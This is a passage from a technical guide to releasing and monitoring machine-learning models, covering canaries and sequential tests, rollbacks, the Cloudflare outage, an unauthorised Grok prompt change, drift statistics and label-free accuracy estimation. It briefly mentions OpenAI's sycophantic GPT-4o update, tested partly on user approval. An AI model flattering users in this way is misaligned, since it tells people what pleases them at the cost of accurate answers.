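The loan-default model suits this well because it only returns a score. Suppose that in one week the old model declines 240 of 2,000 applicants and the new one would decline 280. They disagree about 120 people: 80 whom only the new model would decline and 40 whom only the old one would. Staff can read those 120 files instead of all 2,000. The disagreements don't show which model is right, but a pattern among them, such as most of the 80 being self-employed, gives the lender something to investigate.

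A shadow run is less informative for the shop's assistant because the customer responds only to the old model. Once the two models give different replies, the shop can't see how the customer would have responded to the new one. The shop also has to pay for two models at once, and it has to disconnect the new one from anything that pays money or sends messages, or customers could get two refunds.

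A week is a sensible minimum for most services because weekend requests often differ from weekday ones. The team can move on when the technical faults have stopped and somebody has explained the main disagreements. A longer shadow run won't show how people react to the new model, since nobody sees its answers.

### How many requests a canary needs

A canary shows how people react, but some of them may get bad answers. It also needs more traffic than people tend to expect. Suppose 0.5% of requests to the old assistant fail, and the new version doubles that to 1%. The shop sends 1,000 requests to the new version and sets an alarm at ten failures.

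If the new version is healthy, the shop should expect 5 failures, and chance alone will produce ten or more about 3% of the time. If the rate has doubled, it should expect 10, but the actual number will fall below ten nearly half the time. The alarm therefore catches the doubling only about 54% of the time. Lowering the alarm to eight failures would raise this to 78%, but the false alarm rate would rise to 13%. More requests improve detection without that penalty:

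| Requests | Expected failures if healthy | Expected failures if doubled | Alarm at | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20 | 17 | 3% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 25 | 50 | 36 | 2% | 98% |

If the assistant gets 10,000 requests a day, a canary with 10% of the traffic takes five days to receive 5,000 requests. If the failure rate has doubled, the canary will produce about 25 extra failures in that time. Releasing the new version to everyone would have produced about 250.

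Large faults show up much sooner. If the new version fails on 5% of requests, an alarm set to go off at four failures in the first 200 requests will catch it 99% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 2%. So it makes sense to start with a very small canary, which can detect only large faults, and then enlarge it to detect smaller ones.

These figures hold only if software can recognise a failure. Software can easily count crashed requests, but someone may have to grade the conversations to find wrong statements about the refund period. A canary can also measure the wrong thing, as when OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update relied partly on users' approval.

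### Comparing versions at random

Setting the alarm at ten failures also assumes that the old failure rate is still 0.5%. If a courier strike begins during the canary, both versions may fail more often, and the shop will wrongly blame the new one. The shop can avoid this by choosing at random which customers get the new version and comparing them with customers who have the old one at the same time. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix does this for its apps. The shop should assign customers rather than single messages, so that nobody switches models halfway through a conversation.

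The comparison group needs to be large. Suppose each version gets 1,000 requests and there are 15 failures in total. An alarm that goes off when at least 12 of them come from the new version has a false alarm rate of about 2%, but it would catch a doubling of the failure rate only 21% of the time. With a comparison group this small, the old version's failure rate is uncertain as well as the new one's. The old version is still answering most of the shop's customers, so a larger comparison group takes almost no extra effort.

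Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, handle busy and quiet periods by looking at which version produces the next failure. If the new version gets 10% of the traffic and both versions are equally reliable, the next failure has a 10% chance of coming from the new version. If the new version's failure rate has doubled, the chance is (0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9), or about 18%. Neither number changes when an event such as a strike raises both failure rates by the same proportion.

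Averages can hide problems here too. Netflix, for example, measures the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. A new version can lengthen the longest delays without changing the average, and those delays probably affect people whose connections were already slow. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of delays.

### Looking at the results more than once

A canary lasts for days, and checking it before the end helps get a bad version out of service quickly. But each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the shop applies its ten-failure alarm to a fresh batch of 1,000 requests every day for ten days, a healthy version has about a 27% chance of setting it off at least once.

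Testing data repeatedly as it accumulates causes the same problem. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests, each with a nominal 5% false alarm rate, raised 64 and 57 false alarms. A *sequential test*, which keeps its false alarm rate below a set limit no matter how often it is run, raised none.

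Lindon and Malek's sequential test for failures is simple enough to calculate by hand when the two versions get equal traffic. Suppose there have been *n* failures so far, and *a* of them came from the new version. The score is

2ⁿ / ((*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *a*))

where C(*n*, *a*) is the number of ways to choose *a* items from *n*. If the versions are equally reliable, the chance that this score will ever reach 20 is at most 5%, so the shop can raise the alarm as soon as it does.

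Suppose there have been 25 failures, 18 of them from the new version. That would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test, but the score is only 2.7, so the canary continues. If the new version had produced 20 of the 25, the score would be 24 and the canary would stop. The sequential test requires stronger evidence at any given moment so that you can check the results whenever you like.

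With enough traffic, that drawback is small. One Netflix canary detected a drop in successful video starts after 11 seconds, and another detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken at least half an hour. Lindon and Malek describe a bug at a large streaming company that affected about 60% of devices and showed up in less than a second. The shop, however, has only about 50 failures a day across all its traffic, so it would probably need several days to confirm that the failure rate had doubled in a 10% canary.

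### When to increase the traffic

If no alarm has gone off, the new version may be healthy, or the canary may be too small to reveal a problem. Suppose the new assistant fails on 5 of its first 1,000 requests, the same rate as the old one. The upper 95% limit on its true failure rate is just over 1%, so the shop can't rule out a doubling. With 25 failures in 5,000 requests, the limit falls to about 0.7%.

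The shop should therefore decide beforehand how much worse the new version may be, as it did with the margin at the release gate, and increase the traffic once the data rule out anything worse. Lindon and colleagues build this rule into their test, so a canary ends either when it finds a difference or when any remaining difference is too small to matter. A team that checks repeatedly needs a sequential confidence limit for this too, because an ordinary one is valid for only one check.

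A reasonable plan for the shop would be 1% of traffic for two days, 10% for at least a week and then 50% for a day or two before full release. The 50% step mainly tests load, since a model that copes with 1,000 requests a day may slow down at 5,000. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in steps, starting with a period of restricted use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes the next steps as access for a limited number of organisations, then for paying ChatGPT users over the following few days.

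A canary of practical length is too short to show whether the lender's new borrowers will repay. The lender can cap the number and size of the loans that the new model approves in its first months, to limit the loss if the model is wrong.

### Rolling back

If the canary fails, the team sends all the traffic back to the old version. This is quick if the old version is still running but can be very slow otherwise.

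The team has to restore everything that shaped the old model's answers. For the assistant, that includes the model version, the instructions, the help pages, the tools and the settings. For the lender, it includes the code that prepares the data and the cut-off for declining applicants. Suppose the lender introduced its new model with a cut-off of 8% instead of 10%. If it restores the old model but leaves the cut-off at 8%, it will decline applicants it would have approved before the change. The simplest protection is to give the whole set one version number and make it impossible to restore the parts separately.

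Software can safely order a rollback during a canary because the old version is known to work, most customers are already using it, and a false alarm only delays the release. An engineer on duty should also be able to order one without waiting for a manager. Releasing again should be harder than rolling back, and a repaired version should start at the release gate. The system should allow only one automatic rollback before a person has to step in, since otherwise it might keep switching between versions.

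The old version is sometimes more dangerous than the new one, for instance because the new release closed a security hole. The new version may also have saved data in a format the old one can't read. In those cases, the shop would do better to turn off the affected function, such as refunds, and pass those requests to staff.

A rollback changes only future answers. It doesn't recover refunds the assistant has already paid or recall a message sent to the wrong customer, and an applicant whom the lender wrongly declined may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Bad answers can also affect the restored model. If the new assistant promised a customer 90 days for a refund, that promise is still in the conversation, and the old assistant may repeat it. The shop therefore needs to record which version handled each request, so that staff can find the affected customers and correct the mistakes.

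### Changes that bypass the release gate

These safeguards protect an organisation only if its changes go through them. Teams often treat a new model as a release but edit a prompt, a setting or a data file directly in the live system. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a serious outage on 18 November 2025 because of a data file.

Cloudflare (2025) describes a machine learning model that the company uses to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a "feature file", which lists the traits it should consider. Because bot operators change their tactics quickly, software generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to the entire network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. This caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows, and the file, which normally had about 60 features,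 grew past the limit of 200.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic-handling software at the time. The faulty file made the new version crash and return error pages. With the same file, the old version returned no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. A canary that measured only error rates would not have detected the problem in the old version.

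An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, within minutes of the first customer errors, but most traffic wasn't flowing normally again until 14:30. Cloudflare's engineers spent much of that time finding the cause. They were introducing the database change gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence, which strengthened that suspicion. Staged releases can therefore make a fault harder to diagnose unless engineers can quickly see which outputs came from the changed part.

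Engineers fixed the problem with a rollback that took three steps. They stopped the system from producing new files, inserted an old file that they knew was good, and restarted the software. If they had only replaced the bad file, the next automatic update could have brought it back.

Cloudflare said afterwards that it would check its own generated files as strictly as files from users, and add more switches for turning features off across the network. A check for duplicate rows or a sudden jump in size would have stopped this file. A canary could also have worked, even though the file had to go out quickly. Running it on a few machines for even a minute would have made the crashes obvious, and a check on the distribution of bot scores would have revealed the zeros.

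xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had a release process that covered prompts, but someone got around it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then made claims about violence against white people in South Africa. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the change circumvented xAI's code review and that the company didn't disclose who had made it.

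The model hadn't changed, so repeating its release tests with the approved prompt wouldn't have revealed the problem. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss. Only the checks would prevent a bad change, while the other two measures would help people notice one after it took effect.

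xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, and The Decoder (2025) later reported that the company had reversed further prompt changes after Grok gave racist answers. A rule that staff must request a review is weak if they can still edit the live prompt without one. It is safer to have the live system accept only prompts that carry a record of approval, and to have software regularly compare the prompt in use with the approved copy.

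Suppliers' updates are harder to control because the organisation doesn't make them. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its Astra system card on 22 September 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists an October update to both. A shop that uses such a model should find out whether the name in its software always refers to the same version. If the supplier offers a fixed version, the shop can stay on it until a new one passes its tests. Otherwise, the shop can run a small set of its own questions every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. It should also keep a second model that has passed the gate, because a supplier may not let customers go back to the old version.

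## Detecting drift in live inputs and outputs

A drift monitor needs no labels, so it can warn the lender within days that its applicants or the model's scores have changed. Its builder has to choose a baseline, a window of recent data to compare with it, a statistic, a threshold and the slices to check separately.

### Choosing the baseline and the window

Applicants from the first few weeks after release give the lender a better baseline than the training data, which is the usual choice, provided somebody has checked that the applicants' data was sound. The training data contains no declined applicants, because only approved borrowers have a known outcome. A monitor that compared all new applicants with it would mislead the lender by showing drift from the first day.

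Some monitors compare each month with the one before, which reveals sudden changes but can miss slow ones. Suppose the share of applicants below a certain income rises by 2 points a month, from 25% to 49% over a year. On the population stability index, explained below, each monthly step scores about 0.002, which looks like no change. Comparing the end of the year with the start gives 0.25, which many banks would treat as serious. The lender should therefore keep a fixed baseline even if it also uses a moving one.

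*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) points out that small windows react quickly and large ones give steadier readings. It also argues that the choice of window partly determines what counts as drift. In its example, an average climbs gradually by 10 units, but a monitor that compares the first half of the period with the second finds a difference of only about 5. A drift reading therefore means little unless you know which two periods it compares.

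### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI). To apply it to income, the lender divides the baseline applicants into bands, finds the share of recent applicants in each band and calculates

PSI = Σ (recent share − baseline share) × ln(recent share / baseline share)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all the bands. Suppose there are four bands that each held 25% of the baseline applicants, and recent applicants are poorer:

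| Income band | Baseline | Recent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

The index is about 0.23. No band's contribution can be negative, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. The highest band adds the most because it has lost more than half its share.

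*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual cut-offs for the population stability index to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. Below 0.10 a bank does nothing, between 0.10 and 0.25 it investigates, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, instead treats anything above 0.2 as a significant change, so our reading of 0.23 counts as significant by that limit but only calls for investigation by Lewis's. Potgieter and colleagues call Lewis's cut-offs arbitrary, and *Statistical properties of the population stability index* (Yurdakul and Naranjo) notes that people use them without reference to error rates.

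The cut-offs also stay the same regardless of the number of cases. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of recent cases roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bands minus one. With four bands and 30 applicants, the index exceeds 0.26 by chance about 5% of the time. With 200 applicants, the equivalent limit is 0.04. A reading of 0.23 could therefore easily be due to chance with 30 applicants, but almost certainly not with 200.

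Potgieter and colleagues simulated the effect with ten bands. When nothing had changed, the index reached 0.25 in about 24% of samples of 50 cases, but in none of the samples of 500. They also simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.1. The measured index reached 0.25 in 55% of the small samples and 0.03% of the large ones. They regard the 0.03% figure as a failure to detect the shift, which is debatable, because an accurate measurement of 0.1 should stay below 0.25. But it is hard to defend a rule under which the same shift so often requires a new model at 50 cases and almost never does at 500.

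Empty bands cause a more practical problem. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out that the formula gives an infinite result if no recent applicant falls in a band. Some software skips the empty band and some replaces the zero with a tiny number, so two tools can give very different readings for the same data.

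### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and maximum mean discrepancy

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test doesn't need bands. For every income *x*, the software finds the share of applicants who earn *x* or less, both in the baseline (F_baseline) and recently (F_recent). The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_recent(*x*) − F_baseline(*x*)|

In the four-band example, the bottom two bands held 50% of applicants and now hold 70%. This 20-point gap is the largest at any band boundary, so D is at least 0.20. With a large, fixed baseline and *n* recent cases, a gap above roughly 1.36/√*n* occurs by chance only 5% of the time. For 200 applicants the limit is about 0.10, so 0.20 is clear evidence of a change. The test works only for values that have an order, such as income, while the PSI also works for unordered categories, such as whether someone applied online, by phone or in a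 branch.

Both methods usually check one feature at a time. Suppose the lender's high-earning applicants used to have high debts and its low-earning applicants low debts, and now it is the other way round. The overall distributions of income and debt are the same as before, so neither method would detect the change. But many applicants now have a low income and high debts, a combination that may have been rare in the model's training data.

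*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole applications. The software gives every pair of applications a similarity score *k*, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. It then calculates

MMD² = average *k* within the baseline + average *k* within the recent data − 2 × average *k* between the two

If nothing has changed, applications from different periods are as similar to each other as applications from the same period, and the result is close to zero. A common similarity score is *k* = exp(−*d*²/σ), where *d* is the distance between two applications and σ sets the scale.

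Suppose we code low as 0 and high as 1, set σ to 1 and have equal numbers of high and low earners. Within each period, half the pairs are identical (*k* = 1) and half differ in both features (*k* = 0.135), so *k* averages 0.568. Any pair from different periods differs in exactly one feature (*k* = 0.368). MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40. The software then shuffles the applications between the two periods many times, recalculating MMD² each time, to find out whether chance could produce a value that large.

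MMD is harder to use than the other two. Its value has no everyday meaning, and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of cases. Features with large values can also dominate the distances, so the lender has to rescale income and years in the job before combining them.

The shop's assistant receives text, which the shop must first turn into numbers. The shop can apply the PSI to the share of messages on each topic, and MMD to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

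### Slices, repeated tests and false alarms

A change in a small group can be missed when all applicants are checked together. Suppose one branch, with 5% of the lender's applicants, starts recording monthly income instead of annual income, and all its applicants fall into the lowest of the four bands. That band's share of all applicants rises from 25% to 28.75%, and the PSI is only 0.007. Checking the branch separately would make the fault obvious, because every applicant would be in one band. Changes can also cancel out in the model's outputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two features that shift in opposite directions, one raising the predicted risk and the other lowering it, so that the average score stays the same.

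Checking slices means running more tests, though, and a test at the 5% level flags about 5% of readings even when nothing has changed. If the lender tests 20 features in each of ten regions every day, it runs 200 tests and can expect about ten false alarms a day.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test runs at the 0.025% level. At most 5% of healthy days, or about 18 days a year, then have any false alarm. But the lender needs roughly 2.6 times as many cases to have the same 80% chance of detecting a given shift.

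Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features. With a cut-off of 0.2, the PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days when each day had 50 cases, on 29 days with 100 cases, on fewer than two with 200 and on none with 300 or more. The lender could therefore avoid many false alarms by pooling several days of data for its smaller slices. Singh also says that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The uncorrected KS test raised alarms on an average of at most 0.4 days out of 30, although even a single test at the 5% level should average 1.5. The software was probably applying a stricter rule than the paper describes.

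With a large enough sample, a significance test will flag even a trivial change. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a lender's clients moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but few people would rebuild a model over a change of half a percentage point.

*Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in US cancer records. Chi-square tests flagged most pairs of years, although the differences were small. The researchers recommended the PSI instead and reported values as high as 2.96, which would mean a very large change. But they had entered percentages where the formula needs fractions, which made every result 100 times too large. The highest value should have been about 0.03,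 well below Lewis's lower cut-off. Testing a new monitor on an example with a known answer, such as the four bands above, would quickly expose this mistake.

An alert should fire only when a change is too large to be chance and large enough to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the change in a way that doesn't depend on the number of cases. Potgieter and colleagues let the user set a tolerable shift for each category and test whether the real shift exceeds it, but their recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. In their example with 10,000 customers in 20 equal groups, the model is due for rebuilding when the groups shift by about 31 customers each. A group that grows by that much goes from 5% of customers to 5.3%, and the PSI is about 0.004. A large lender that used this setting could get the trivial alarms it was trying to avoid, so it would do better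 to base the tolerance on what a shift would cost.

Seasonal changes are real and often large, but don't usually call for action. If more people borrow before Christmas, a monitor with a year-round baseline may raise the same alarm every December. The lender can also compare December with the previous December, and use week-long windows so that each contains one weekend. Last December may have been unusual too, so this comparison shouldn't replace the year-round baseline. These adjustments also depend on someone knowing about the pattern. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, reports that knowledge of seasonal patterns is often scattered across chat threads, outdated documents and individual engineers' heads.

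### Fixed windows and running methods

A monitor with fixed windows tests each day or week separately, so it treats a slightly high reading the same way even if the previous ten were slightly high too. Running methods accumulate that evidence. The most useful comparison between the two is *detection delay*, the time from the start of a change to the alarm, when both have similar false alarm rates.

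CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a running method from the 1950s. Suppose the lender declines 12% of its 285 or so daily applicants, and chance moves the daily figure by about 2 points in either direction (one standard deviation). The lender wants to know if the true rate rises to 14%. Each day, the software updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + today's percentage − 13)

Each day, the monitor subtracts 13 from that day's percentage and adds the result to a running total. The 13 is halfway between the healthy rate and the rate the lender wants to detect. If four days bring 14%, 15%, 12% and 16%, the total goes from 0 to 1, 3, 2 and 5. The alarm goes off when the total passes 10.

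The table compares this rule with two fixed windows. The comparison assumes that daily readings are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the change starts at the beginning of a week.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the rate rises to 14% | Average delay if the rate rises to 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day above 18% | 740 days | 44 days | 2 days |
| Weekly average above 13.8% | 810 days | 12 days | 7 days |
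| CUSUM total above 10 | 930 days | 10 days | 3 days |

At 14%, the model declines about six extra people a day, so there would be roughly 250 extra declines before the daily rule triggered an alarm and about 60 before CUSUM did. A well-chosen weekly window works nearly as well as CUSUM for this small rise, but it can't flag a sudden jump until the week ends.

CUSUM must be tuned to detect a change of a particular size. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids this by automatically adjusting the length of its window of recent readings. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part at different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would likely explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older readings. The window therefore grows while the readings are stable, which helps detect slow changes, and shrinks after a sudden change. Both methods can monitor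 any number tracked over time, but researchers mostly test them on a model's error rate, which requires labels.

### How well drift detectors perform in tests

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) published an early systematic comparison of drift detectors, *Failing Loudly*. They used two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of animals and vehicles, and altered the test images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating the images and removing examples of one class. They then gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 test images and checked whether it flagged a difference at the 5% level, repeating this over five random splits of the data.

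Images contain hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so most of the detectors first reduced each image to a few numbers. The best method overall ran a KS test on each of the image classifier's output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction. It detected 47% of shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. The same tests on the raw pixels detected 36%, 54% and 72%. MMD did no better overall than many separate KS tests, which surprised the researchers.

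This is useful for anyone with a classifier, since the software already produces its outputs. However, the lender's model returns only one number per applicant, and many different changes in the inputs could leave the distribution of that number the same, so the lender should monitor the inputs too. Small shifts were also much harder to detect. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones, and even with 10,000 images it detected only 54% of small ones.

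Newer comparisons haven't produced a clear winner. In Singh's simulation, the ages in the data rose gradually over ten days. When the full rise was 20 years, the KS test took 2 days on average to detect it and the PSI took 2.6. When it was 5 years, the KS test took 7.4 days and the PSI took 5.2. MMD with default settings never detected any rise. The paper mentions no rescaling of the features, so columns with much larger numbers may have outweighed the change in age.

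Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets to which they added artificial drift. A detection counted only if it came during the change or within 500 to 2,500 cases after it, depending on the dataset. In one experiment, they changed the correct answer for a whole class of cases. ADWIN detected 47% of these changes when sudden and 27% when gradual, while CUSUM detected 18% and 11%.

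One of the best detectors, SEED, found 59% of the gradual changes, but only 23% of its alarms were correct. Another, GMA, found every change, but only about 8% of its alarms were correct, too few to be much use. Most of the detectors monitored the model's errors and got the correct label immediately after each prediction, which gave them a large advantage over any detector the lender could build. The researchers also shuffled the data first, which removed any seasonal patterns that might have caused false alarms.

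*Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS) for IoT* (2026) shows the same trade-off. On one dataset, a detector called SCSD missed 2% of drifts but raised 1,650 false alarms. Another detector, STUDD, raised 30 false alarms but missed 96% of drifts. The paper's own method missed 29% and raised no false alarms, though researchers' methods often do well in their own tests.

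Gower-Winter and colleagues question whether drift detectors should be used to decide when to retrain. On 11 data streams, they compared a model that replaces its weaker parts when it detects drift with a similar one that retrains on all past data at regular intervals. When both could update equally often, the scheduled model was more accurate on eight of the 11. If labels arrive quickly, retraining on a schedule may therefore work better than waiting for an alarm. The lender's newest labels describe loans from a year ago, so retraining can't keep up with recent changes, and the lender still needs a monitor to detect them.

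### Harmless drift and harm without drift

Even a correct drift alarm doesn't mean that the model is getting worse. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The detectors flagged the change, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. Rabanser and colleagues also found drift between the standard training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were random samples of the same data. The sixes in the two sets leaned at slightly different angles, a difference that was highly statistically significant but appeared to be harmless.

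The same change in a drift statistic can have several causes, so a person has to look at other evidence to identify the right one. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website that predicts which customers will leave. Visits from younger users suddenly drop, and the monitor raises an alarm. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the team can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, so the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, and engineers need to repair the software.

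Harm without measurable drift is more dangerous because nobody gets an alarm to investigate. Some of it comes from small groups or new combinations of features, which slices and MMD can help reveal. But neither helps with pure concept drift, which leaves the inputs and the model's scores unchanged. The detectors that Cerqueira and colleagues tested included ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs. It found 96% of sudden changes when they shuffled the order of the features, and none when they changed the correct answers.

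Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that inflation or higher interest rates can harm a debt-collection model in this way, because customers look the same as before but find it harder to pay. The lender could then have a PSI of zero on every feature and still be approving far too many loans that will go bad. To find out before the year is over, it needs early evidence of who is repaying.

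## Measuring accuracy when correct answers arrive late or never

Every method for measuring accuracy without correct answers makes an assumption about how a model's inputs relate to those answers. If the assumption fails, the method still produces plausible numbers, and no one can tell from the data that they are wrong. An organisation that wants to be sure has to collect some correct answers, though often far fewer than people expect.

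### Two worlds with the same applicants and scores

Suppose that in two possible versions of next year, the same people apply to the lender and the loan-default model gives them the same scores. The approved borrowers' average predicted chance of default is 2% in both. In one version, 2% of them default, while in the other, living costs have risen and 4% default.

A monitor that uses only applications and scores receives identical data in both worlds, so it raises an alarm equally often in both. If its false alarm rate in the 2% world is 5%, its detection rate in the 4% world is also 5%. An alarm that went off at random 5% of the time would do just as well. This is true however many applications and scores the monitor uses, and whatever it calculates from them. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this result for models that rank company shares.

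In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested four label-free monitors on 1.37 million real loans from the lender Lending Club. When the outcomes changed but the applications stayed the same, the monitors' readings did not change at all. This result was certain in advance because none of the monitors reads outcomes. The drift was artificial, so the experiment can't show how often real drift affects outcomes alone. A recession would probably change who applies for loans as well as who repays them.

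But even when the inputs visibly change, they can fit different default rates equally well. Suppose 20% of approved borrowers have high debts and default 6% of the time, while the rest default 1% of the time, which makes 2% overall. The share with high debts then rises to 21%. If each group still defaults at its old rate, the overall rate is now 2.05%. But if defaults have become more common, while defaulters and other borrowers each look the same as before (60% of defaulters have high debts, compared with about 19% of other borrowers), the overall rate must be 4.45% to produce the 21%.

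*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine a model's accuracy on the new data only if a further assumption fixes P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of each correct answer given the inputs. No single method can therefore work for every kind of drift.

Waiting for labels avoids the problem, but Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An alarm that relied on labels went off soon after the decline began when labels were instant, but never went off during the simulation when they arrived a year late. Few organisations seem to have solved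 this, since Naveed and colleagues found only two sources in their review that monitor concept drift at all.

### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

If the lender assumes that similar borrowers still behave as they used to, it can estimate its default rate immediately. The usual method is *confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE), which the monitoring software company NannyML released in 2022. CBPE requires the model's scores to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 3% of the people with a score of 3% actually default.

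NannyML's *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)* explains the calculation. If a fraud model gives a payment a 90% probability of being fraudulent and labels it as fraud, the label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Averaging these chances over all payments gives the expected error rate without needing the correct answers. For approved loans, the expected default rate is just the average score, so four borrowers with scores of 1%, 2%, 2% and 3% have an expected default rate of 2%.

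This is more useful than a drift statistic because, if the student campaign brings in riskier borrowers and the average score rises from 2% to 3%, the lender gets an estimate in units it cares about. But in the 4% scenario, CBPE still estimates 2%. NannyML warns that the method doesn't work under concept drift. CBPE also can't estimate an accuracy below 50% for a model that picks the likelier of two answers, because it gives every prediction at least a 50% chance of being right.

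A change in the mix of applicants can cause errors too. Suppose that among people with a score of 3%, students default 5% of the time and everyone else 2.5%. When students make up 20% of that group, the average is 3% and the scores look calibrated. If their share rises to 60%, the true rate rises to 4%, but CBPE still estimates 3%.

Białek, Kuberski and Perrakis (2024), in *We Don't Need No Labels*, correct for this by reweighting the old labelled cases. They train a classifier to tell old applications from new ones, and use its output to estimate how much more or less common each kind of applicant has become. In the example, each old student case would get a weight of 3 and every other old case a weight of 0.5. Recalibrating the scores with those weights gives the right answer, 4%. If the old data contained no students, there would be no student cases to reweight.

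They tested the method on more than 600 combinations of US census data and models, and it gave the best estimates for all three performance measures tested. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result for a later version on more than 900 combinations. Most of these researchers work for NannyML. In the 2024 tests, the new data also came from only one or two years after the labelled data, so the results give little evidence of how the method would perform after a sudden change in the economy. A separate comparison, *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025), found that the best estimator depended heavily on the case.

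Garg and colleagues' own method, *average thresholded confidence*, doesn't need calibrated scores. Suppose the shop uses a small classifier to sort messages by topic, and staff find that it sorted 900 of 1,000 messages correctly. The software finds the confidence level that exactly 900 of the 1,000 messages exceed, say 0.62. If 84% of next month's messages exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 84%. On standard image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

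The estimate is reliable only if the same threshold still separates about the right number of correct answers from wrong ones. If the shop decides that messages about damaged parcels now belong under "complaints" instead of "returns", the classifier will sort them wrongly with the same confidence as before, so the estimate won't change.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains a second model to predict the deployed model's mistakes. The method tracks the share of live cases that the second model flags as likely errors and raises an alarm if that share rises too far. The second model can be fairly inaccurate, since it only has to rank risky cases above safe ones. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if wrongly flagged cases don't become more common after release.

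The researchers trained income models on census data from each US state and ran them on other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. Any rise in the error rate counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial. But this monitor would also raise no alarm in the 4% world. That wouldn't violate its guarantee, which covers false alarms but not missed failures.

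### Early outcomes and audit samples

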